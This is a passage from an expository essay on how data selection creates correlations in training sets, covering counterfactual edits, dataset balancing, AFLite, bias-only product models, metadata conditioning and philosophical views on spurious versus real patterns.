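Suppose 100 film reviews mention a certain director, and 90 of them are favourable. Editors change other words in each review but leave the director's name alone. If the edits reverse half of the favourable labels and half of the unfavourable ones, 45 reviews stay favourable and 5 become favourable. The edited set then has 50 favourable reviews out of 100, so the name no longer predicts the label. If the edits reverse none of the labels, 90 of the edited reviews will be favourable, and if they reverse all of them, 10 will be.

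Gardner and colleagues analyzed edits of this kind for two datasets, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about paragraphs) and IMDb (film reviews). For each word, they calculated how often the label had changed in the edited examples containing it. The median was 0.43 for BoolQ. Many words in the original questions had a detectable link to one answer, but almost none in the edited questions did. For IMDb the median was 1.00, because every edit had reversed the label, and the links between words and labels looked much the same as before.

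The theory assumes that whether an edit changes the label is independent of which words the example contains and which words the editor changes. Gardner and colleagues offer the result as a guideline and acknowledge that no human editor can meet this condition. For example, someone who wants to turn praise into criticism will replace "amazing" with a word like "awful", so "amazing" will still appear mostly in favourable reviews after editing. Editors can also create new artifacts, for instance if they usually reverse a sentence's meaning by adding "not".

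The target of one half applies to training on only the edited examples. If we train on the originals as well, always reversing the label is better for any word the editors leave in place. In the director example, 90 of the 100 originals and 10 of the 100 edited versions are favourable, so exactly half of the combined 200 are favourable. Edits like IMDb's could therefore remove the link between a director's name and praise while keeping the one between "amazing" and praise, which would be preferable under Eisenstein's argument.

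### Deleting examples

Deletion is a selection step, so the odds-ratio rule applies to it. The soft filter's selection factor was 0.25. If we delete half of the documents that are well written but not linked, and half of those that are linked but not well written, this second step has a selection factor of (1 × 1)/(0.5 × 0.5) = 4, which cancels the first. The remaining counts are 360, 480, 480 and 640, so writing quality and links are unrelated in the documents that are left.

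The remaining documents still don't match the population, since about 43% are well written, compared with 20% before any filtering. Aiming for an odds ratio of 1 was right only because the features were independent in the population. If the same 2,920 documents had been a random sample from a population with an odds ratio of 0.25, deleting half of those two groups would have hidden a real relationship.

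We can restore the population's proportions by deleting documents so that the share we keep of each group is inversely proportional to the share the filter kept. If we keep a ninth of the documents with both features, a sixth of those with only one and all of those with neither, we are left with 40, 160, 160 and 640 documents, exactly a tenth of each group in the original population. This requires the same knowledge as weighting and discards two-thirds of the data, but the correction doesn't fade as a network trains.

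People who balance datasets usually aim to make the label independent of some other attribute. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, show that whether this works depends on the causal graph. They trained networks to tell low digits from high ones in images with a strip of coloured noise, whose colour was strongly correlated with the label. The networks were 94% accurate on images with the same correlation, but 72% accurate when colour and label were unrelated, and only 38% accurate on the worst-performing group. After balancing colour against the label, the last two figures rose to 88% and 84%.

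Balancing helped much less when the researchers changed how the images were generated. In one version, a green cross was also correlated with the label. After they balanced the colour, the cross still predicted the label, and accuracy on the worst group was 56%. In another version, the colour depended partly on the digit and partly on a hidden factor. The researchers balanced the label against the hidden factor, but the colour still contained information about the label, and accuracy on the worst group was zero.

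### Deleting what a model finds easy

Unlike balancing, *AFLite*, a filtering method introduced in *WinoGrande* (2019), doesn't require someone to name the unwanted feature. *WinoGrande* starts with 53,000 commonsense puzzles about pronouns. RoBERTa, trained on 6,000 of them, turns each of the other 47,000 into a list of numbers. AFLite trains many simple linear classifiers on random subsets of these lists and uses them to predict the labels of the remaining examples. It deletes examples that the classifiers usually get right, on the theory that an example this easy probably contains an artifact. *Getting Sick After Seeing a Doctor?* (2023), which applies the method to questions about the order of events, uses 20 classifiers and deletes an example if more than 80% of the predictions for it are correct.

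*Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020) emphasises that AFLite can remove artifacts no one knew about. But AFLite's decisions depend on both the input and the label, so it can distort any relationship between them. Suppose 90 of 100 sentences with "nobody" are contradictions, and the classifiers predict "contradiction" whenever they see the word. AFLite would delete those 90 and keep the other 10, so in the filtered data "nobody" would be evidence against contradiction. AFLite also tends to keep examples with wrong labels, for the same reason that tests built from models' failures do.

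*Dataset cartography*, which Swayamdipta and colleagues introduced in 2020, avoids part of this problem. It tracks a model's confidence in each example's label during training. Confidence stays high for easy examples, stays low for many mislabelled ones and fluctuates for those classed as ambiguous. Researchers can then train on only the ambiguous examples, which leaves out many mislabelled examples as well as the easy ones.

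Gardner and colleagues applied their test for artifacts to SNLI's ambiguous examples and to a random sample of the same size. Far fewer words in the ambiguous examples had a detectable link to a label, and weak links had decreased as well as strong ones. But they still find it unsatisfying to discard a whole example because of one word. In SNLI, examples containing "nobody" are almost always labeled contradiction, so a filter might remove the word from the dataset entirely.

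### Does balancing remove real knowledge?

Schwartz and Stanovsky argue in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* that balancing removes either too little or too much. Balancing single words removes too little, because a model can still memorise that "very good" is favourable and then misjudge "not very good". Balancing longer phrases eventually removes everything there is to learn. In Eisenstein's sentences about food, "isn't disgusting" is favourable and "isn't delicious" is not. If we balanced these pairs of words too, each would be favourable half the time, and the dataset would contain no information about what the sentences mean.

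They also object that some of these correlations are knowledge. People are usually happy to receive a gift, and elephants are usually taller than zebras. Writers leave such things unsaid, so readers have to assume them by default. A model trained on data in which half of all gifts disappoint would not learn to assume that a gift makes people happy.

Schwartz and Stanovsky also cite how soon models master filtered datasets as evidence against ever more aggressive filtering. On HellaSwag, for example, accuracy rose from 47% to 93%. They think larger models do this by finding subtler spurious correlations, but the scores would also rise if the models had become better at the task. They accept that balancing removes some spurious correlations and can help models generalise.

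Their objection is strongest against methods that treat every correlation alike. AFLite can't distinguish a correlation that annotators created from one that exists in the population, since both make examples easy to classify. A curator who knows the population's odds ratio can delete examples until the dataset matches it, so the elephants in it are still taller than the zebras. A curator who doesn't know the ratio has to either guess which correlations to remove or leave the data unchanged and train a separate model of the bias.

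## Can a learner model the collection process separately from the world?

A model trained on selected data normally learns P(Y | X, S=1) as one undivided relationship. We can call it an *undivided learner*. A *two-part learner* would represent the population's P(Y | X) and the selection probabilities separately, and combine them to predict the cases in the dataset:

P(y | x, S=1) = P(y | x) × s(x,y) / Σ P(y′ | x) × s(x,y′)

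where the sum runs over all the labels. Because it keeps the two parts separate, it can drop or replace the second one.

### How to tell the two learners apart

Both learners make the same predictions on new data from the same collection process, so they get the same scores on ordinary tests. Their predictions differ when we specify that the collection process has changed.

Suppose both learners train on the web documents that passed the soft filter, where 27% of linked documents and 60% of unlinked ones were well written. We then ask them about documents from elsewhere, describing the new collection process but giving no new examples:

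| Where the documents come from | Undivided learner: share well written among linked, unlinked | Two-part learner: the same shares |
|---|---|---|
| The soft filter | 27%, 60% | 27%, 60% |
| No filter | 27%, 60% | 20%, 20% |
| The spam filter | 27%, 60% | 43%, 13% |

The learner should get no new examples, because an undivided learner would also change its predictions after retraining. The new collection process should also be unfamiliar. A learner trained on several collections could store a separate relationship for each and switch between them without representing the population, but it would have no prediction for a process it hadn't trained on.

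Since many populations can give the same dataset, a two-part learner also needs some information about the filter or the population.

### The same examples can support different conclusions

Bayesian statistics shows how information about the collection process should affect what we learn. Suppose a building has 1,000 doors, and a key card opens either the laboratory's 10 doors or all 100 doors on the ground floor, including those 10. We learn of three doors that the card opens, all in the laboratory.

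If someone picked these doors at random from the ones the card opens, allowing repeats, the picks are strong evidence that the card opens the smaller set. Each pick had a 1 in 10 chance of being that particular door if the card opens 10 doors, and a 1 in 100 chance if it opens 100. Three picks therefore favour the smaller set by 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 to 1.

If someone instead picked three doors without regard to the card and then tried the card on them, the examples favour neither hypothesis, because the card was certain to open those three doors under both.

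We multiply our prior odds by these odds. If we thought beforehand that the larger set was 50 times as likely as the smaller one, the odds would be 20 to 1 for the smaller set under the first procedure and still 50 to 1 for the larger set under the second.

Psychologists call the first procedure *strong sampling* and the second *weak sampling*. The advantage that strong sampling gives to smaller hypotheses is called the *size principle*. In the terms used for photographs, strong sampling is selection by label, because a door enters the dataset only if the card opens it. Under weak sampling, the label doesn't affect which doors enter.

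Hayes, Banner and colleagues (2019), in *Selective sampling and inductive inference*, extend this to other selection rules. They use a function S(d), which is 1 if an observer could have seen case d and 0 if the collection process hides it. The probability of seeing d under hypothesis h is then

S(d) × P(d | h) / Σ S(d′) × P(d′ | h)

The denominator is the chance that a random case is visible if h is true. For the key card under strong sampling, it is 10/1,000 for one hypothesis and 100/1,000 for the other, which gives the factor of 10 per example. Hayes and colleagues print their rule without the denominator, which would make selection irrelevant because S(d) is 1 for every observed case. But they also explain that observed cases are a random sample of the visible ones, which implies the denominator.

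### Do people adjust for selection?

*Beware of samples! A cognitive-ecological sampling approach to judgment biases* (2000) argues that the samples people rely on are skewed by what is nearby or noticeable, and that this skew carries over into their judgments because they lack the ability to understand and control for it.

Results are more favourable when people learn the selection rule. In the first experiment by Hayes and colleagues, 100 students saw 20 small birds from an unexplored island, all with a fictional substance called plaxium in their blood. Half read that the expedition had collected only small birds, while the others read that it had collected only animals that tested positive for plaxium. All then estimated how many of ten sparrows, pigeons, owls, ostriches, mice and lizards would have plaxium.

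The second group should give lower estimates for animals unlike small birds. If mice had plaxium, a search for plaxium would probably have turned up some mice, whereas a search for small birds could not have. The students' estimates differed in this way. When some students also saw five other animals without plaxium, such as a crow and a frog, estimates fell clearly among those who believed the expedition had collected only small birds. There was little evidence of a fall in the other group, for whom the absence of such animals from the sample was already evidence that they lacked plaxium.

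The number of examples also mattered, as it should. In another experiment, 225 people learned about rocks on a distant planet from a robot that collected either small rocks or rocks containing plaxium. After people saw two small rocks, the selection rule made no clear difference to their judgments about large rocks. It did make a difference after six, and the evidence for that difference was stronger after twelve.

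People did less well at combining the selection rule with how common each kind of rock was. Hayes and colleagues told 789 people that large rocks were either common or rare, and showed them pictures of six large rocks and one small one, or the reverse. If we take those proportions literally, nine small rocks from a search for plaxium favour "only small rocks have it" over "all rocks have it" by about 40 million to 1 when large rocks are common, but by only 4 to 1 when they are rare. The selection rule should therefore matter much less when large rocks are rare. Hayes and colleagues found no clear evidence of this in that experiment or three similar ones. However, their abstract lists base rates among the factors that changed the effect, citing this experiment and a fourth.

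A later study comes closest to the test that separates the two kinds of learner. Hayes, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *Changing your mind about the data*, showed people twelve small birds with plaxium and explained that a robot had collected them. One robot had a small claw and could pick up only small birds. The other had a camera that detected plaxium. After some people had seen the birds, they read that there had been a mix-up and that the other robot had done the collecting. Everyone then rated how likely six kinds of animal were to have plaxium, on a scale from 1 to 10:

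| Robot named before the birds | Robot named after the birds | Average rating (200 people) | Average rating (560 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claw | Claw | 5.32 | 5.39 |
| Claw | Camera | 4.59 | 4.70 |
| Camera | Camera | 4.66 | 4.65 |
| Camera | Claw | 5.43 | 5.53 |

The ratings followed the robot people heard about last. In the larger experiment, people did not see the birds again after the correction, and half of them had not known a second robot existed. They must have remembered the birds in a form they could reinterpret under a new rule.

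The conditions were favourable, however. The experimenters explained each rule, repeated it to anyone who failed a quiz, and told people to disregard their earlier conclusions. They also used familiar animals. Ransom and colleagues had found in 2022 that a rule had much less effect when people learned it after seeing the data, but Hayes and colleagues think the results differed because that study used unfamiliar objects. Fernbach (2006), in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, likewise found that people followed the size principle more often when he made strong sampling explicit, though not consistently.

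These results are compatible with the pessimistic view if people can apply a selection rule once someone explains it but seldom look for one themselves. Outside the laboratory, people usually get no explanation of how a sample was collected.

### Training a separate model of the bias

Engineers can build a similar split into a classifier. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, first train a *bias-only model*, which sees only the features they distrust. They then train the main model on the whole input, multiplying its probability for each label by the bias-only model's:

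combined probability of label y ∝ p(y) × b(y)

Here p is the main model's probability and b is the bias-only model's. ∝ means the products are rescaled to add up to 1. Training adjusts only the main model, to make the combined prediction accurate. At test time, the bias-only model is discarded and p is used alone.

Suppose that 80% of the hypotheses containing "not" in a dataset are contradictions, 10% are neutral and 10% are entailed. A bias-only model that sees just this word will learn those probabilities. If the main model gives each label a probability of one third, the combined prediction is still 80%, 10% and 10%, which is the best prediction possible from "not" alone. The main model can therefore improve the combined prediction only by using the rest of the input.

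The product has the same form as the formula for the two-part learner, with p in place of P(y | x) and b in place of the selection probability. The two match exactly if selection depends only on the label and the distrusted features, and if those features carry no information about the label in the population. If "not" really is more common in contradictions, b includes this real relationship as well as the annotators' contribution, so discarding b removes both. Balancing a dataset to an odds ratio of 1 has the same drawback.

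Clark and colleagues tested the method on HANS, a set of sentence pairs in which the hypothesis uses only words from the premise. Models trained on MultiNLI tend to label all such pairs as entailment, although "The man hit a dog" does not entail "The dog hit a man". The bias-only model saw only measures of how far the two sentences' words overlapped. These are the results for BERT:

| Training method | Accuracy on HANS | Accuracy on MultiNLI |
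|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.4% | 84.2% |
| Product with the bias-only model | 67.9% | 83.0% |
| Weighting examples the bias-only model gets wrong more heavily | 69.2% | 83.5% |

The product gained 5.5 points on HANS and lost 1.3 on MultiNLI. A loss is expected, since word overlap helps predict labels in data collected like MultiNLI. Simply reweighting the examples did better on both tests. Clark and colleagues noticed that results varied a lot between training runs, so the differences between methods may not be reliable.

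The justification for the product assumes that, among examples with the same label, the distrusted features are independent of the rest of the input. Clark and colleagues tested a case where this assumption fails. They added a digit to the start of each MultiNLI hypothesis that usually indicated the label, and another to the end that indicated whether the first was random. The bias-only model received only the first digit. When the last digit indicated that the first was random, the main model learned to cancel the bias-only model's prediction. On those examples, the main model used alone gave the label suggested by the first digit an average probability of 22.5%, instead of the correct one third.

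Their remedy is to raise b to a power that the main model sets for each example, which controls how much weight the bias-only model gets. This brought the figure to 34.5%. But the main model can also set the power close to zero and learn the bias itself, so they sometimes add a penalty to discourage this. With the penalty, accuracy rose from 39% to 52% on a test of questions about pictures where the usual answers differ from those in training. That gain is probably somewhat inflated because they chose the strength of the penalty using the test set.

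He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, independently proposed the same product. Their bias-only models included one that used hand-picked features, such as shared words and negation, and one that saw only the hypothesis. They reported F1 scores for the pairs in HANS that are not entailed:

| Training method for BERT | Same words, rearranged | Hypothesis is a continuous part of the premise | Hypothesis is a complete clause of the premise | Accuracy on MultiNLI |
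|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 84.5% |
| Product, hand-picked features | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.61 | 81.7% |
| Product, hypothesis only | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.41 | 84.3% |

These gains are large, but removing the modelled bias can't explain all of them. A model that isn't given the premise can't measure word overlap, yet using one as the bias-only model gave the best score on rearranged sentences. One possible reason is that He and colleagues trained BERT for eight passes through the data with their method and only four with the ordinary one. But the hand-picked features helped more with the other two kinds of pair, so it probably matters which bias the bias-only model captures.

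Both methods require researchers to know or guess the bias beforehand. They also need some training examples whose labels the bias alone does not determine. He et al. added a clue to SNLI's hypotheses that revealed the label in a chosen share of the training examples and was random in the test set. If the clue always reveals the label and the bias-only model predicts every training example perfectly, the main model has nothing left to learn, and its test predictions are no better than guessing.

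Even when the method works, the classifier can't determine when to drop the bias, so an engineer has to decide using knowledge of how the data were collected. The engineer can keep the combined model if they expect new data to resemble the training set, or use p alone if they don't.

### Telling a language model where its text came from

Language models can often learn from a record of where each training document came from. *Metadata conditioning* puts information such as a document's web address before its text. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes a version that removes the addresses near the end of training, so that the finished model also works without them. This version sped up training by as much as 33%. Adding a suitable address to a prompt could also improve the model's results or reduce harmful output.

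A model that sees the web address of each training document can learn a separate relationship for each source. If one website publishes only technical articles in dialect and another publishes everyday ones, the model can learn what each site publishes instead of averaging them into one link between dialect and subject. Changing the address in a prompt affects the model's output, which suggests that the model stores some of what it learns by source.

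This is not yet evidence of a two-part learner, because a model could get the same benefit by storing a separate relationship for each source. A model also can't use addresses to learn about what every source left out. If all the websites in the training data mostly write about famous people, comparing them won't show how gender relates to year of birth among everyone else. According to the paper, its authors don't understand how the addresses improve performance.

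### Can language models reason about colliders?

A language model might correct for selection if it understood how selection creates correlations. Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, compared more than 20 language models with 48 students on 11 questions about colliders. The questions described two independent causes of an effect in settings such as the weather or the economy. In one question, the effect and the first cause had occurred, and the models and students judged how likely the second cause was.

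Learning that the first cause occurred should make the second less likely. This is *explaining away*, the same reasoning that links a student's weak grades to her athletics. The students judged a cause to be only about 10 percentage points less likely when the other cause was present than when it was absent. For most of the models, the difference was much larger. Without information about the effect, most models also treated the causes as independent, as the question implied they were, while the students tended to treat them as related.

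Stronger explaining away isn't necessarily more accurate, because the questions didn't state how common or how powerful the causes were. Suppose each cause is present half the time. If each always produces the effect and nothing else does, then given the effect, the probability of one cause is 100% when the other is absent and 50% when it is present. If each cause produces the effect only half the time, and unmentioned causes also produce it half the time, the probabilities are 60% and 54%. Dettki and colleagues found that the students' answers allowed more for unmentioned causes than most models' answers did, but acknowledge that the questions didn't make clear whether to consider such causes.

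When Dettki and colleagues replaced the variable names with random strings of characters, most models still showed strong explaining away, so they were not just recalling facts about the weather or the economy. Adding irrelevant text weakened the effect in many models, but asking them to reason step by step largely restored it.

Solving these problems doesn't show that a model corrects for selection in its own training data. Each problem supplies the causal graph and states that the effect occurred. But when a model fills in the pronoun in a sentence about a teenager in 1801, the sentence contains no information about who gets a Wikipedia page. To correct for that selection without being prompted, the model would have to connect a correlation it has learned with the selection that produced it.

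The two tasks also require inference in opposite directions. In the collider problems, a learner starts with independent causes and infers what follows once the effect has occurred. To correct for selection, it has to work back from a correlation among selected cases to what holds in the population.

A more direct test would use a filter whose selection probabilities the researchers know. They could train a model on documents that passed the filter, along with a description of how the filter worked, and then ask it about unfiltered documents and documents from a new filter. A two-part learner's answers should match the right-hand column of the table for the soft filter. Comparing this model with a second one, trained on the same documents without the description, would show whether the first used the description.

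## Is a learner that has learned the collection process mistaken?

Most learners don't represent the population separately from the process that selected the data, and ordinary training doesn't reward them for doing so. A learner that picks up a correlation found only in the dataset has done what its training rewards. Whether it is also mistaken depends on whether we take its predictions to be about the population or about data selected in the same way.

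### What training rewards

Engineers usually train classifiers and language models to minimise *log loss*. If a learner gives probability q to the correct answer, its loss is −ln q. The loss is 0 when q is 100%, 0.69 when q is 50% and 2.3 when q is 10%. The unit is the *nat*, which equals about 1.44 bits.

Suppose a learner sees whether a document is well written and gives a probability q that it has many links. If a share p of such documents in the dataset are linked, the average loss on them is

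−p ln q − (1−p) ln(1−q)

The slope of this expression is (q−p)/(q(1−q)), which is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above it, so the loss is lowest when q = p. Since p is a share of the documents in the dataset, the learner that minimises log loss matches P(Y | X, S=1).

The soft filter shows how much this matters. It left 2,920 of the 10,000 web documents, and 45% of those are linked: 27% of the well-written ones and 60% of the badly written ones. In the population, 20% of documents are linked, however well written they are. These are the average losses, in nats per document, for three ways of predicting links:

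| Probability that a document is linked | Loss in the dataset | Loss in the population |
|---|---|---|
| 27% if well written, 60% if not | 0.634 | 0.771 |
| Always 45% | 0.689 | 0.640 |
| Always 20% | 0.850 | 0.500 |

Using writing quality improves predictions by 0.055 nats per document within the dataset. In the population, a learner that uses it does 0.27 nats worse than the best possible predictor, while one that ignores it and always predicts 45% does only 0.14 nats worse. The best predictor for the population has the highest loss of the three on the training data.

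The correlation increases the learner's loss mostly in combination with the wrong base rate. The learner gives badly written documents, which make up 80% of the population, a 60% chance of being linked. If it expected 20% of all documents to be linked but kept the odds ratio of 0.25, it would give well-written documents a chance of about 7% and the rest 23%. Its loss would be only 0.02 nats above the optimum.

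### Generalising in an unintended direction

If the task is to predict links across the whole web, relying on the quality of the writing is a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes shortcuts as a failure to generalise "in the intended direction", not as a failure to learn or to generalise at all.

Their simplest example is a small network trained to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learned to use location instead of shape, so it did well on new pictures arranged the same way but could only guess when location no longer indicated the answer. A rule based on shape would have fitted the training pictures too, and so would counting white pixels, because the moons were smaller. Geirhos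 and colleagues write that the intended rule is "in the eye of the beholder".

They also tell a story about rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences in the colour of its walls, though rats have poor colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint. The smell was a reliable guide to the maze, so the mistake was the researchers' belief about the rats' eyesight.

A learner trained on the filtered documents is in a worse position than the network with the stars and moons. There, the intended rule fits the training pictures as well as the shortcut does, so a different design can favour it. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which looks for the same patterns everywhere in a picture, could not have taken the shortcut. With the filtered documents, the intended answer of 20% fits the training data worse, by 0.22 nats per document. A preference for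 that answer would have to be strong enough to override the evidence in the dataset, and only information about the filter or the population would justify it.

Failing to generalise as intended is also a broader fault than being wrong about the population. Geirhos and colleagues apply the term "shortcut" to classifiers that recognise cows by the grass around them. Cows usually stand on grass, so a classifier that relies on grass is right about most cows but fails on those at the beach.

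### Are predictive features ever errors?

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that some apparent errors of classifiers only reflect a difference between classifiers and people. It studies *adversarial examples*, which are images that someone has altered too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make a classifier get them wrong. The paper traces these errors to patterns in the data that do predict the label but that people can't see, whereas many researchers had treated them as flaws in the models.

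They define a feature as a function f(x) that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is *useful* if the average of y × f(x) is positive. It is *robust* if that average stays positive even after an adversary has made the most harmful permitted change to every image. Features that are useful but not robust help the classifier on ordinary images but mislead it on altered ones. Ordinary training does not distinguish them from robust features, because both reduce the loss.

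To show that non-robust features are predictive, Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They altered each training image slightly so that an existing classifier would put it in a randomly chosen class, then labelled it with that class. To a person, the result looks like a dog labelled "cat". They trained new classifiers on only these images, and they got 63.3% of the unaltered test images right, where guessing would get 10%. In a harder version, they gave every image in a class the same wrong label, so that everything a person could see pointed to the wrong answer. Accuracy was still 43.7%, compared with 95.3% after ordinary training.

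Ilyas and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are a "fundamentally *human* phenomenon". People think a cat's ears are a proper reason to call it a cat and a faint pattern of pixels is not. But for a classifier trained only for accuracy, one predictive feature is as good as another. On this view, when we call the classifier's rule an error, we express a preference about which features it should use.

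The experiment is good evidence that the classifiers were not just fitting random noise in the training set, but it doesn't cover every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge exceptions, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates adversarial examples that use predictive features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one particular trained model. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that accuracy is not enough, and that if non-robust features were as useful as natural ones, a model should also be able to learn good internal representations of images from them alone.

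The test images came from the same collection process as the training images, which is the experiment's main limitation for our question. The experiment therefore shows that these features are predictive under P(Y | X, S=1), but leaves open whether they are predictive in the population.

The argument about human preferences also doesn't carry over to dataset-only correlations. Whether a classifier should use ears or pixels is a matter of preference, and perhaps so is whether we want to know about the whole web or only about documents that passed a filter. But once we have chosen the whole web, a learner that predicts that 60% of badly written documents are linked is wrong, whichever features we prefer, because the actual figure is 20%.

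### Artifacts that help people who understand them

The philosopher Cameron Buckner argues in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) that the debate over adversarial examples has overlooked *artifacts*, which are patterns that arise from the interaction between the thing we are studying and our way of processing it. An artifact is neither random noise nor a feature of the thing itself. A lens flare, for example, gives information about the position and brightness of the lights in a scene, but the scene itself contains no flare, and much of the flare's appearance comes from the lens.

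Another of Buckner's examples is the migraine aura, a jagged shape that spreads across the field of vision. When he lived in Germany, he had visual migraines only while cycling through a certain forest, probably because of sunlight flickering between the trees. An aura was therefore a perfect sign that he was in that forest on a sunny day, though nobody would call it a feature of the forest.

The correlation between writing and links fits this description well. The documents and the filter produce it together, and it is informative to someone who knows that. For instance, if we know that the two features are independent across the web, we can use the correlation to measure the filter, because the odds ratio of 0.25 in the dataset equals the filter's selection factor. Someone who didn't know about the filter could mistake the correlation for a fact about the web.

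Buckner adds that whether something is an artifact depends on our purposes. The director J. J. Abrams wanted lens flares in his first *Star Trek* film, so they were part of the intended picture. Likewise, someone studying the filter wants to measure the correlation.

Two of the tests for artifacts that Buckner proposes bear on selection. One is to train many different kinds of model on the same data and put more trust in features that all of them find. This can expose artifacts of a particular network design, but every good model trained on the filtered documents will find the same correlation. To expose that correlation, we would have to vary the collection process instead of the model.

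Buckner's other test is to intervene. Taking medicine for a migraine changes nothing about the forest, which suggests that the aura is not part of it. Buckner worries that requiring every real feature to pass such a test may be too strict. For our purposes it is, because cows and grass are correlated in the population even though laying turf on a beach doesn't produce cows.

### Which correlations last

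Eisenstein argues that "no meaningful definition of spuriousness" is possible without knowledge of the subject. The filtered documents support this, since very different populations could have produced the same counts.

Knowledge of the subject can also help us guess which correlations will hold in other settings. Eisenstein draws on the idea that complex systems consist of fairly independent parts, only a few of which usually change from one setting to another. In language, how often people say something changes more readily than what the words mean.

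By this reasoning, a correlation that depends on a filter tends to be fragile, because people can easily change the filter. If someone adjusts a threshold or hires new annotators, the relationship between writing and links changes even though the web has not. But if a search engine indexes only documents that pass the soft filter, its engineers can rely on the correlation as long as the filter and the web stay the same.

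### Is the correlation a real pattern?

People sometimes say that correlations found only in a dataset aren't real. We can test this against the definition in *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991), which says a pattern is real if it allows some description of the data that is shorter than listing every item, whether or not anyone has found that description.

Suppose we want to tell someone which of the 2,920 filtered documents are linked, and she already knows which are well written. A plain list of yeses and noes takes 2,920 bits. A code designed for the overall share of linked documents, 45%, takes about 2,900. A code designed for the separate shares of 27% and 60% takes about 2,670, plus fewer than 20 to state the two shares. The correlation shortens the description by more than 200 bits, so by Dennett's criterion it is a real pattern in these data.

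The criterion is fairly good at excluding chance correlations. With only 29 documents, a correlation of the same strength would shorten the description by about two bits, which is fewer than the bits needed to state the correlation. But the criterion doesn't distinguish correlations that a filter created from those already in the population. Dennett's example shows that a pattern's origin doesn't matter on this criterion. He had a program print six frames of black and white bars with different amounts of random noise. In the last frame the noise covers the bars completely, so no description in terms of bars is shorter than a list of the dots. Dennett is reluctant to say that this frame still contains the pattern, although the same program produced it.

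By this criterion, the pattern is real in the dataset but not in the population. A code designed for a 20% share takes about 7,200 bits to describe which of the population's 10,000 documents are linked. The code designed for 27% and 60% takes about 11,100 bits, which is worse than a plain list. Even with the base rates corrected, a code that used the correlation would take about 7,500 bits, still more than the first code.

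Dennett calls a frame of data "a window on an indefinitely larger world of further data", and asks of the patterns in people's behaviour, "What is the pattern a pattern *of*?" The correlation here is a pattern of web documents that pass this filter, so the larger world is all the documents that would pass it, not the whole web.

The philosophers James Ladyman and Don Ross developed Dennett's idea further by arguing that a real pattern also has to *project*, or hold for cases we haven't observed yet. Whether a dataset-only correlation meets this requirement depends on which unobserved cases we mean. The correlation between writing and links projects to any number of new documents that pass the soft filter, but not to the 7,080 documents that the filter discarded.

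In *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, McAllister (2026) doubts that any criterion can separate real patterns from spurious ones. He points out that we can split a dataset into a pattern and a remainder in infinitely many ways, and that scientists treat several of these patterns as evidence of different causes. In sea-level measurements, for example, oceanographers attribute a bulge of about 20 kilometres at the equator to the Earth's rotation, a difference of about 150 metres between Iceland and Sri Lanka to uneven gravity, and smaller differences to tides, winds and currents. McAllister concludes that if any pattern corresponds to a structure in the world, all of them do.

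On this view, the correlation between writing and links is also evidence of a structure, the filter, which is as much a part of the world as the web is. That seems right, so "not real" is a poor description of what is wrong with the correlation. But McAllister's wider conclusion matters less for datasets. He assumes no prior knowledge of what the world contains, because he is asking how we could learn that from patterns. People who build datasets usually know that they used a filter, and can keep some of what it discards. They can then attribute one part of a correlation to the filter and the rest to the documents.

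### Three things a prediction can be about

Much of the disagreement goes away once we specify what a prediction is about. Suppose a learner trained on the filtered documents gives a probability of 60% that a badly written document is linked. We could take that as a claim about the next document to pass the filter, about documents in general, or about the effect of making a document worse:

| Claim | Learner's figure | Correct figure |
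|---|---|---|
| The next badly written document that passes the filter is linked | 60% | 60% |
| A badly written document from the population is linked | 60% | 20% |
| A well-written document from the dataset will be linked after someone spoils its prose | 60% | 27% |

For the last row, we have to assume that writing quality has no effect on links. Of the well-written documents in the dataset, 27% are linked. If someone made their prose worse, the links would not change, so 27% would still be linked.

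This is the counterfactual fragility that Price describes. Making an admitted student less athletic would not make her more academic. Price and Wharton give a starker example in *Bell Correlations as Selection Artefacts*. You and Death each choose to travel to Damascus or Aleppo, and if you choose the same city, you die. In a survey of survivors, everyone will have gone to the city Death did not choose. If a survivor had gone to the other city, she would have met Death there, but she might wrongly conclude from the survey that Death would have chosen differently too.

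The timing of an intervention also matters. Suppose someone spoils the prose of the 2,000 well-written documents in the population before filtering. The filter keeps 240 of the 400 linked ones (60%) and 160 of the 1,600 unlinked ones (10%). Of the documents that pass, 60% are linked, as the learner predicts, although no document has gained a link. A researcher who spoiled documents at random and looked only at those that passed the filter might conclude that bad prose causes documents to gain links.

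A prediction about an intervention can come true if something guarantees that the case will be selected. In Price's story, Fate guarantees Holly's admission, but a determined person can have a similar effect. Suppose a filter accepts only websites with good writing or many links, and the owner of a website will do whatever it takes to get past it. If she stops working on the writing, she will have to find links.

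The distinctive fault of dataset-only correlations is that they hold in the collected cases but not in the population. They can break when someone intervenes, but so can correlations that exist in the population, like the one between cows and grass.

Writing about pronouns, McMilin says the correlations that BERT and RoBERTa learned between dates and gender may be predictive for people with Wikipedia entries, but will not necessarily hold for men and women in the real world.

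### Does a predictor claim anything?

One can object that a bare predictor's output isn't a claim about any particular set of documents. The predictor receives a 0 for bad writing and returns 0.6, and nothing in its parameters determines whether the 0.6 is about the web, the filtered documents or documents that someone plans to rewrite. On this view, only the person who applies the number to the wrong documents has made a mistake.

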